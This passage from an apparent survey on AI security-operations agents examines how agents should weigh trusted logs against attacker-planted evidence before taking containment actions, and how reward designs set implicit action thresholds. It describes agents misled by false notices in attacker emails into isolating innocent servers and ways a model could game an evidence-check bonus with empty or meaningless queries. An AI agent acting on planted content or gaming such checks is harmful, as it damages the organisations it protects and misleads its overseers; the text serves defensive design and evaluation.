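| Derive | One piece of content is a transformation of another | Compare the two and trace how one produced the other |
| Depend on | A step's arguments or behaviour would have been different without the content | Remove or change the content and run the step again, or track information flow |
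| Support | The content justifies a claim or a condition for an action | Have a person or model compare the two |
| Contradict | Two pieces of content conflict | Compare them |

Evidence can have one of these relations to an action without the other. The false notice may cause an agent to isolate H2 without justifying it. H2's endpoint log may be a good reason to leave the machine connected but have no effect on an agent that has already decided.

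Wang and colleagues leave order in time out of their list of relations because one step can follow another without depending on it. EGAR combines order in time with a match between the record and the target. It is easy to calculate and reproducible because it needs only an ordinary log, but no amount of extra detail in that log would show whether the evidence influenced or supported the action. They advise anyone building an auditable agent to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on tools for rerunning steps and on a consistent procedure for judging support.

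An agent's explanation of an action may cite a record the agent did not use, or leave out one it did. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a citation, or a statement in the model's reasoning that it relied on a record, as a declaration by the agent that still needs checking. If an agent cites H2's endpoint log as its reason for isolating H2, the citation mainly helps a reviewer find the record to read.

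Their scheme organises the question and has not been tested as a defence. None of the benchmarks they catalogue covers the whole chain from source to action, so a system may do well on a benchmark that checks citations and another that tracks untrusted data without anyone having tested both properties on the same run.

### Three stricter definitions

A stricter definition can require one of the following:

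- **Support:** trusted evidence that the agent has fetched supports the action.
- **Survival:** the agent would still take the action if the untrusted material were removed.
- **Sufficiency:** trusted evidence alone is strong enough to justify the action.

All three should reject the isolation of H2 if the false notice caused it. Blocking A is a more useful test because it is the right action, but the agent first sees A's name in the attacker's email.

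| Definition | Block A | Isolate H2 because of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| EGAR | Passes once the agent finds A in the proxy log | Passes once the agent reads H2's endpoint log |
| Support | Passes once the agent has H1's endpoint log | Fails, because the log shows only the usual software |
| Survival | Depends on whether the agent would have found A without the email | Fails |
| Sufficiency | Depends on how much evidence a block requires | Fails |

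#### Support

H1's endpoint log shows that an unfamiliar program started from a download and connected to A. This supports blocking A, wherever the agent first saw the name. The proxy log is weaker support. It shows that H1 contacted A soon after the email arrived, so the employee probably followed the link, but people also follow links to harmless sites.

In the worked episode, the agent blocked A at step 4, before reading H1's endpoint log. EGAR counts the block as evidence-gated, but a strict reviewer would say the agent acted one query too early. If the reviewer accepts the proxy record, two of the five actions (blocking A and isolating H1) pass the support test, for a rate of 40% instead of EGAR's 60%. Otherwise, only one passes, and the rate is 20%.

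Reviewers will disagree about such cases, so the definition needs a fixed standard for how much support is enough. Two people may still apply that standard differently, as Liao and colleagues' annotators did when they decided which information could authorise an action.

Support also has to be judged against all the relevant evidence the agent has found. Otherwise the agent could cite a record of H2 contacting B and leave out the endpoint log that clears H2.

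#### Survival

Deleting the email and running the case again is an unreliable test of survival, because it can reject a justified action. In the worked episode, the agent searched the proxy log for A because the email contained the name. Without the email, it might still start from the alert about H1, read H1's endpoint log and find A there. But if it looked only at the sign-in log, it would reset the account and never block A, and the test would reject the original block even though the logs fully justified it. An investigation that begins with a suspicious email and has no separate alert would almost always fail the test.

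A less strict version keeps the logs that the agent fetched, deletes only the email, and has the model choose its next action again. The email may have told the agent where to look, but the model must decide from the logs alone. The model is much more likely to choose blocking A again under this version. PROVISO's removal question is similar, but it covers only instructions, so the false notice would stay.

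Model outputs also vary between runs, as Canale's triage verdicts did, so a single rerun can make an email look influential when it wasn't. Comparing several runs with the email to several without it would be fairer, but would take several times as much compute.

The more serious weakness is that an action can survive for a bad reason. If GPT-5.2 tends to block billing services regardless of the evidence, it may well block B even without the email. The test would correctly show that the attacker did not cause the block, but the block would still be wrong. Survival can therefore test for manipulation, but it cannot establish on its own that an action is justified.

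#### Sufficiency

Trusted evidence can partly support an action, so it matters whether that evidence is strong enough by itself. Suppose a company allows its agent to block a domain when the probability that it is malicious is at least 90%. Based on the logs, the odds that domain A is malicious are 4 to 1, or 80%. A stranger has also sent an email linking to A, and such an email is five times as likely if the domain is malicious, regardless of what the logs show. Adding the email raises the odds to 20 to 1, or about 95%.

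Blocking A then passes the support test but fails the sufficiency test, because the agent reaches 90% only by counting the attacker's email. The agent would have to find another trusted record before blocking A. This may seem too strict, since the email did contain a link to A and the mail server recorded the email's arrival.

But the attacker chooses which domain to link to, and could send the employee a link to B instead. When the employee clicks it, H1 contacts B, and the proxy correctly records a visit soon after a suspicious email. An agent that still multiplies the odds by five would be counting a visit the attacker caused as evidence against the company's billing firm.

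Sufficiency therefore fits containment best. The agent can use the email to decide where to look, but only trusted records count toward the decision to act. The target should also come from those records. A link can forward a browser to another domain, so the malicious file may not have come from the domain named in the email. If the software takes the domain from the connection recorded in H1's endpoint log, a misleading name in the email cannot become the target.

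The agent also has to look for evidence against the action before deciding that the evidence is sufficient. Otherwise, the false notice could lead it to stop looking once it finds the proxy's record of H2 contacting B.

### Checking whether the evidence supports the decision

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents do with the evidence they find. Its test replays four days of recorded company telemetry through a live monitoring system. For each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by attacks, an agent starts with the alert alone, chooses what to search for, and then either closes the alert or passes it to an analyst. Closing an alert needs justification, as containment does, but EGAR counts only containment actions.

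The researchers tested GPT-4.1 with five common ways of organising its work. In some, the model went through the case once, while in others it carried out several investigations or reviewed its own conclusions. It closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts with all five. It did best with the simplest, a single pass with up to three tool calls.

Empty searches were a major source of error. With ReAct, a method in which each result guides the next search, the agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, and the agent may have searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine.

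When agents found no records, they closed most attack alerts as well as harmless ones. Across the five methods, they closed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts this way. Treating an empty search as reassuring was therefore right about 82% of the time, but mainly because so many of the alerts were harmless to begin with.

Further searching did not reliably help. ReAct passed on 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches was empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Some of these alerts may have been harder to investigate. Still, the result suggests that the number of queries is a poor measure of care. EGAR has a related weakness because it counts a fetch regardless of what the agent learned from it.

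Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In the first method, 74 of the 95 changes happened without any new record, so the model was mostly reinterpreting what it had already read. An extra instruction to "check that the evidence supports the action" may therefore cause more errors than it fixes if the same model carries it out in the same context.

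#### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA, a system that divides the work between four agents:

1. The Strategist decides what evidence to look for, and the Executor runs the searches. Every result goes into a ledger whose entries nobody can overwrite.
2. The Strategist commits to a proposed decision and cites the ledger entries that support it.
3. The Adversary, which sees the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning, looks for contradictions and missing information.
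4. The Judge decides the case or names the evidence that is still missing and orders another round.

The Judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or that the search was thorough enough. An empty search result does not count as such evidence by itself. Passing an alert to an analyst requires concrete evidence of malicious activity.

AIDA closed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Based on the published scores, about 12 of the alerts it passed on were harmless. The Judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and overturned no right ones, which contrasts sharply with the self-review results. In a separate test on a smaller set of alerts, removing the Judge lowered the F1 score from 0.952 to 0.895. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1.

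However, the detection rules alone separate attacks from harmless alerts almost perfectly in this set. Two rules for single or repeated web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that forwarded every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would miss only five attacks and raise no false alarms. Without reading any evidence, it would have an F1 score of 0.989, above AIDA's 0.958. The agents weren't told about this shortcut, so the comparison between methods still has some value, but the scores don't show that AIDA can judge difficult evidence. The attacks were mostly scans of a web server, with no planted explanations that could mislead the Judge.

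This division of work would suit containment quite well. If the Strategist proposed isolating H2 and cited its endpoint log, the Adversary could point out that the log shows only invoicing software. The Judge would then have a specific conflict to resolve and could ask for the proxy records or refuse the action.

A designer could turn this into a sufficiency test by showing the Judge only trusted records. The request would contain the action, the target and references to those records. It would omit the Strategist's written argument, because a model that has read the email might repeat the false notice in its own words. The Judge could still misread the logs, but the email could no longer influence it directly. This design still needs to be tested with planted evidence, which neither OpenSec nor the alert-triage study has done.

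### The effect of the trust labels

OpenSec uses trust tiers to calculate EGAR, but Barnes has not analysed how the tiers affect the models' behaviour. It is therefore unknown whether the models made more mistakes with untrusted evidence, or whether corroboration helped. A model could ignore every label and still score well on EGAR if it happened to query the logs before acting.

The only observation on this point is a worrying one from development, when models were less likely to take containment actions if the evidence lacked realistic trust and provenance information. Barnes concludes that unrealistic tests may underestimate how willing models are to act. Another possibility is that a "verified" label on one record made the whole case look more convincing, including the parts without that label.

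The observation comes without figures. The labels were also added as part of a more realistic design, so other changes may have caused the difference. An experiment could test this by running identical episodes with the labels shown, hidden and swapped between sources, and comparing the error rates. If agents isolate H2 more often when the labels are visible, a company would do better to keep the tiers in the gate and out of the prompt.

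Barnes also notes that OpenSec covers one common kind of attack, runs no real malware, and has no human analysts for comparison. Without that comparison, it is hard to say what a good EGAR would be. An experienced analyst who recognises an attack from a single alert might isolate the machine at once and score zero for that action, even if it was the right decision.

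## What filtering costs and where to set the threshold

A rule that counts only trusted records will sometimes block a justified action because the evidence for it is in a source the rule excludes. Agent-Lock, for example, rejected 6% of valid actions. The agent also loses time looking for better evidence, and the attacker can use that time. A stricter filter prevents more false accusations but blocks more justified actions and adds more delay, so a company has to decide how much evidence each kind of action needs.

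### Evidence lost with a source

*APTInvestBench* measures how much of an attack investigators could still prove after losing some of their records. It contains 56 simulated break-ins, modelled on published reports of real ones, with 16.4 million log records. For each step of an attack, it lists the combinations of records that would prove the step happened. For example, one record may identify a file's creator only by a process number, while another links that number to a program, so it takes both to prove which program created the file. With complete logs, 70.1% of the provable steps need at least two records.

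The main study used ten of the break-ins, with 75 attack steps between them. The researchers removed records in six different ways and counted the steps that remained provable:

| Condition | Records that remain | Steps still provable |
|---|---|---|
| Full telemetry | All | 97.3% |
| Matched benign removal | All except some harmless background records | 97.3% |
| Group sampling | All endpoint records and about half of the groups of network records | 94.7% |
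| Endpoint only | Records from sensors on the machines | 85.3% |
| Targeted suppression | All except those needed to prove a chosen step | 85.3% |
| Tiered retention | The last four to eight hours, depending on the source | 65.3% |
| Network only | Records from network sources | 37.3% |

Either endpoint or network records alone can prove 19 of the 75 steps (25.3%). Only endpoint records can prove another 45, only network records can prove nine, and nothing can prove the remaining two. Losing the network records would therefore make nine more steps unprovable, compared with 45 for the endpoint records. The first loss is small partly because endpoint sensors also record network connections.

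These conditions only roughly approximate dropping a trust tier, because they remove records by where they were collected rather than by how trusted they are. In the fixed table for the example incident, the endpoint and proxy logs are both verified, so a rule against untrusted evidence would keep both. The network-only condition is closest to a company no longer trusting the sensors on compromised machines. The company could still use records from its other machines, but much of the attack happens on the compromised ones, so the loss could still be large.

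The result for targeted suppression is less informative because the researchers deleted records until a chosen step became unprovable, so the number of lost steps depends mainly on how many they chose. None of the conditions adds planted evidence, so the benchmark measures the harm of excluding a source but not the benefit. An agent also doesn't have to prove every step of an attack to justify isolating H1, since one well-supported step may be enough.

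The amount of data in a source is a poor guide to its value. Canale removed one layer of logs at a time from the simulated company. Without the records of running programs and network connections in the company's production systems, the detection software found 28% of attacks, down from 72%. Removing the performance and tracing logs, which made up 14% of the volume, had no measurable effect.

An agent can also fail to use evidence that is still available. Across the eleven models in *APTInvestBench*, searches returned enough records to prove 44.3% of the provable steps on average, but the models' reports cited enough for only 25.0%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found enough for 75.5% and cited enough for 48.2%. A gate that checks only the records cited in a request would therefore block some actions even though the agent had found the evidence to justify them. The gate could avoid this by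 searching the harness's full list of tool results for supporting evidence.

The citations also varied a lot between runs. When the researchers removed the network records, the models no longer properly cited 35.5% of the steps that they had cited with full telemetry, even though the remaining records could still prove all of them. But when the researchers removed only harmless records, the models also stopped properly citing 21 of 81 such steps, or 26%. Much of the 35.5% may therefore be variation between runs, although the two comparisons cover somewhat different steps.

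### The cost of waiting

In OpenSec, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of 40 episodes. In each of those 15, it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and then submitted a report, and the attacker reached exfiltration, the last of the five stages.

A company that chose Sonnet 4.5 for its low false-positive rate would therefore partly be selecting for inaction. A strict provenance gate could also lead to inaction by blocking a model that does try to act. If H1's endpoint log arrives 20 minutes late, the gate will prevent the model from isolating H1 for those 20 minutes.

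OpenSec can't show how much harm such a delay would do in practice, because its attacker keeps advancing through a short, fixed sequence unless the agent stops it. A real intruder might wait for weeks or copy the data within minutes.

### When an action is worth the risk

The standard way to weigh these costs is to compare expected gains and losses. Let p be the probability that an action is right, for instance that the machine the agent wants to isolate really is compromised. Let B be the benefit of a correct action compared with doing nothing, and C the cost of a wrong one, both in the same unit. The expected gain from acting is:

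pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the agent should act when:

p > C / (B + C)

An agent should act only if the odds that the action is right exceed C/B, where C is the harm a wrong action does and B is the benefit of a correct one. If the harm equals the benefit, the threshold is a 50% chance that the action is right. If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80%.

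The table applies the rule to four actions, with invented values in hours of lost work:

| Action | Benefit if right (B) | Cost if wrong (C) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket about H2 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Isolate H1, one employee's computer | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Isolate H2, the invoicing server | 50 | 200 | 80% |
| Isolate a domain controller | 100 | 1,900 | 95% |

In the earlier corroboration example, two reports that an attacker could have planted gave a 12% probability that the machine was compromised. That is high enough to open a ticket, so untrusted evidence can justify one, but it is too low to isolate even H1.

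One suspicious record from a log outside the attacker's control raised the probability to 58%, enough to justify isolating H1 but not H2. A second such record, independent of the first and equally strong, would multiply the odds by ten again and raise the probability to 93%. The agent could then isolate H2, but it would still have to ask a person about the domain controller.

#### Reversibility

The amount of staff time a wrong action wastes depends on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose that isolating H2 by mistake wastes ten hours of staff time for every hour it is disconnected, and that nobody notices for 20 hours. The total is the 200 hours shown in the table. If a person reviews every isolation within an hour, the total falls to 10 hours and the threshold falls from 80% to 10/60, or about 17%.

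Being able to undo an action helps only if somebody discovers the mistake soon. Agent-Lock requires a rollback plan with each request, but the plan limits the harm from a mistaken isolation only if a person or program checks whether to use it. No later review can limit the damage from an action such as wiping a disk that has no backup, so the threshold for such actions has to stay high.

A company could also have each isolation end automatically after an hour. This limits the harm from a mistaken isolation but makes a correct one less useful, because the intruder may still be there when the machine reconnects. A low threshold also encourages repeated attacks. An attacker who can get H2 isolated for an hour with one false notice can send another the next day. The rule above doesn't account for this because it applies to each decision separately.

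#### Asset criticality

Security teams usually demand more evidence before they disconnect an important machine. The rule supports this only if importance increases the harm from a mistake more than it increases the benefit of a correct action. An intruder on a domain controller can do enormous damage, so stopping one may be worth far more than the 100 hours in the table. If the benefit were also 1,900 hours, the threshold would be 50% instead of 95%.

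A high threshold makes the most sense for a machine like H2, which many people need but which would give an intruder little further access. For a domain controller, both mistakes are very harmful, and a third option is often best, such as blocking one suspicious account while a person investigates. An absolute ban on isolating critical machines, like the one in Agent-Lock, is reasonable only if a person is available to take over quickly.

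From the simulated response policies, Canale draws the compatible conclusion that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases with high confidence and little potential for damage. However, the simulation included only one containment action, isolation, so it did not test how the threshold should differ between actions.

#### Checking before acting

An agent can usually either act now or check first. Suppose a machine has a 70% probability of being compromised, isolating it correctly gains 40, and isolating it wrongly loses 60. The threshold for isolating it is 60%, so the agent could act immediately, with an expected gain of 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10.

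It could instead query a trusted log that shows suspicious activity on 90% of compromised machines and 9% of others, and isolate the machine only if the log does. If the delay lowers the benefit of a correct isolation from 40 to 35, the expected gain is:

0.7 × 0.9 × 35 − 0.3 × 0.09 × 60 ≈ 20.4

Checking first then has about twice the expected gain of acting at once, even though the evidence had already passed the threshold. If the intruder is moving fast and the delay lowers the benefit to 15, the expected gain from checking falls to 7.8, and the agent should act immediately. The two choices are equal when the benefit after the delay is about 18. Most log queries take seconds, so checking first will usually be better, but waiting hours for a missing log may not be.

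#### Where the probability comes from

Applying the rule requires a probability, and a model's stated confidence is a poor source for it. Canale scored the triage models' confidence using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite also scored 0.25, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. The small models that Canale trained were worse in another way, because they gave every answer a confidence of 0.9.

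A company can't calculate the probability exactly either, because it doesn't know how often attackers plant evidence. This is the best argument for writing the requirement as a trust tier and a number of independent records. This is cruder than a probability, but neither more email from the attacker nor higher stated confidence from the model can satisfy it. The company can still use the rule to decide which actions need stricter requirements, then adjust those requirements after reviewing real cases.

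### Thresholds hidden in rewards

Reinforcement learning gives a model a numerical reward for each attempt and trains it to make attempts that earn higher rewards. The rewards imply a threshold, whether or not the designer calculated it.

Barnes's OpenSec gives +1 for a correct containment action and −0.5 for a wrong one. With B = 1 and C = 0.5, acting raises the expected score whenever the probability of being right is above 0.5/1.5, or one third. Each step also subtracts 0.1, which raises the threshold to 40% if the agent could otherwise finish one step sooner.

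The reward also caps the total penalty for wrong actions in each category. Once an agent has reached the cap, further wrong actions in that category add only the penalty for taking a step, so acting raises the expected reward whenever the probability that the action is right is above 10%. An agent that has already isolated several uncompromised machines therefore has more reason to isolate another.

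Barnes explains that wrong actions are worse than inaction because isolating the wrong server can take down a company's production systems. The reward scores wrong actions below inaction, but the penalty is too small for a server like H2. With a reward of +1, a threshold of 80% would require a penalty of −4.

The models' scores also suggest that this reward favours action. Of the four models in the paper, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest false-positive rate but also the lowest average reward, 2.37. GPT-5.2, which made mistakes in far more episodes, scored 3.07. These totals include points for identifying the attack correctly, so the containment rewards may explain only part of the difference. Barnes warns against using the total reward alone to decide whether a model is ready for deployment.

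The reward has no penalty for failing to contain an attack. Barnes left it out deliberately and suggests adding it once a model has learned to choose the right actions. The penalty would discourage inaction like Sonnet 4.5's, but it would also lower the threshold, because acting correctly would both earn a point and avoid a penalty. With a penalty of 1 for a missed containment, B becomes 2 and the threshold falls from 33% to 20%, unless the designer also increases the penalty for wrong actions.

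Canale used a different reward to train a model that triages alerts. Leaving aside the points for citing the right events, it works as follows:

| Model's verdict | If the alert is an attack | If the alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (close the alert) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it for review is worth 0.5p. Closing is better when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, or when p is below 0.4. A model that maximised this reward would close an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack.

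The "malicious" verdict is worth p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5, which is more than a review when p is above 0.5. A review is therefore the best choice only when the probability of an attack is between 40% and 50%, which is a very narrow range for a system that should pass its doubtful cases to people.

### What training did

Barnes used the OpenSec reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The trained model took containment action in 75% of episodes and made at least one wrong containment in 70%, or about 93% of the episodes in which it acted. The rate of correct containment was 47.5%. Injected text caused violations in 37.5% of cases, and the model submitted its final report in only 25% of episodes.

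Barnes compares the trained model with Sonnet 4.5 but gives no results for the same small model before training, so these poor results don't show that training made it worse. A threshold that is too low could explain them, but a 4-billion-parameter model might have made many of the same mistakes anyway. Barnes presents the experiment as preliminary and concludes that this kind of reward is not enough by itself.

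Canale's experiment is more informative because it has a baseline. It also used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which Canale trained first on labelled alerts and then with reinforcement learning. The training data left out ten types of attack. The table shows how many alerts the models closed in tests that included 170 alerts about familiar attacks, 83 about the types left out, and 159 false alarms.

| Training | Familiar attacks closed | Unseen attack types closed | False alarms closed |
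|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples, one pass | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% |
| Labelled examples, two passes | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (four runs) | 14.1–33.5% | 56.6–85.5% | 94.3–98.7% |
| The same with a five-fold penalty for closing an attack (two runs) | 13.5–17.6% | 43.4–69.9% | 96.2% |

All six runs of reinforcement learning made the model close more alerts of every kind. On unseen attack types, the rate of wrongful closures rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. A second pass through the labelled examples instead made the model close fewer attacks, and it still closed nearly as many false alarms as after one pass.

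Canale suggests that the model learned to close alerts whenever the reward favored it, and that unseen types of attack were wrongly closed most often because the model rated them least likely to be attacks. If so, a larger penalty for wrongful closures should have helped, since a five-fold penalty lowers the probability of attack below which the reward favors closing an alert from 40% to about 15%. In one run, the rate of wrongful closures for unseen types fell from 56.6% to 43.4%, but in the other it rose slightly, from 67.5% to 69.9%.

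The training method may explain why the penalty had so little effect. For each alert, it samples eight answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an alert is for a real attack, and seven answers ask for a review while one closes the alert. A larger penalty puts the closure further below the average, but it increases the standard deviation by the same factor, so the closure's adjusted score is −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5. The size of the penalty matters only in groups with at least three different rewards. A designer who sets a threshold through the reward therefore has to check that the training method preserves it.

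There are three other reasons for caution. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers in each run affected the model, because in the rest all eight answers earned the same reward. One attack type, the use of emergency access without an open incident, accounts for 56 of the 83 alerts about unseen types. In a separate run whose training data included every attack type, reinforcement learning lowered wrongful closures from 26.9% to 15.6%. The experiment is good evidence that such training can make a model less safe on unfamiliar attacks, but the explanation based on the 40% threshold remains unproven.

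### Rewarding the check itself

Barnes has proposed adding EGAR to the reward, with a bonus for containment actions that follow trusted evidence about the target and a penalty for those that don't. This would train the model to check before it acts, which the current OpenSec reward does not do directly.

If the software follows the definition of EGAR strictly, a model shouldn't be able to earn the bonus with a search that returns nothing, because that search has not fetched any evidence. If the software counts the query itself, the model can search for H2 in the wrong hour, get no results, isolate H2 anyway, and still earn the bonus. Even under the strict definition, the model could earn the bonus with a record that clears the target, or earn it many times after one broad search.

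The bonus can also make wrong actions more attractive. Suppose the model gets a bonus of 0.5 whether or not its action is right. After a cursory check, a correct action scores 1.5 and a wrong one scores 0, because the bonus cancels the penalty. Ignoring the small deduction for each step, the threshold falls from one third to zero. A bonus of 0.2 would still lower it to one fifth.

A penalty for unchecked actions avoids this problem. With an extra penalty of 0.5 for containing a target without checking it, an unchecked action is worth taking only above a probability of 67%, while the threshold for a checked action stays at 33%. The model could still avoid the penalty by running a meaningless check, but it would gain nothing from isolating additional machines just to collect bonuses.

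A better reward would depend on what the fetched record contains. OpenSec's scenario files already state which targets are malicious, so a designer could mark which records support acting against each one. The model would avoid the penalty only after fetching a supporting record, and H2's ordinary invoicing log would not count. The training scenarios should also include many cases in which the first trusted record shows that the target is harmless and the correct response is to leave it alone. A model that runs a query only to satisfy the reward would then keep being penalized for wrong actions, and that penalty would have to be large enough to reflect the real harm of disconnecting a server.
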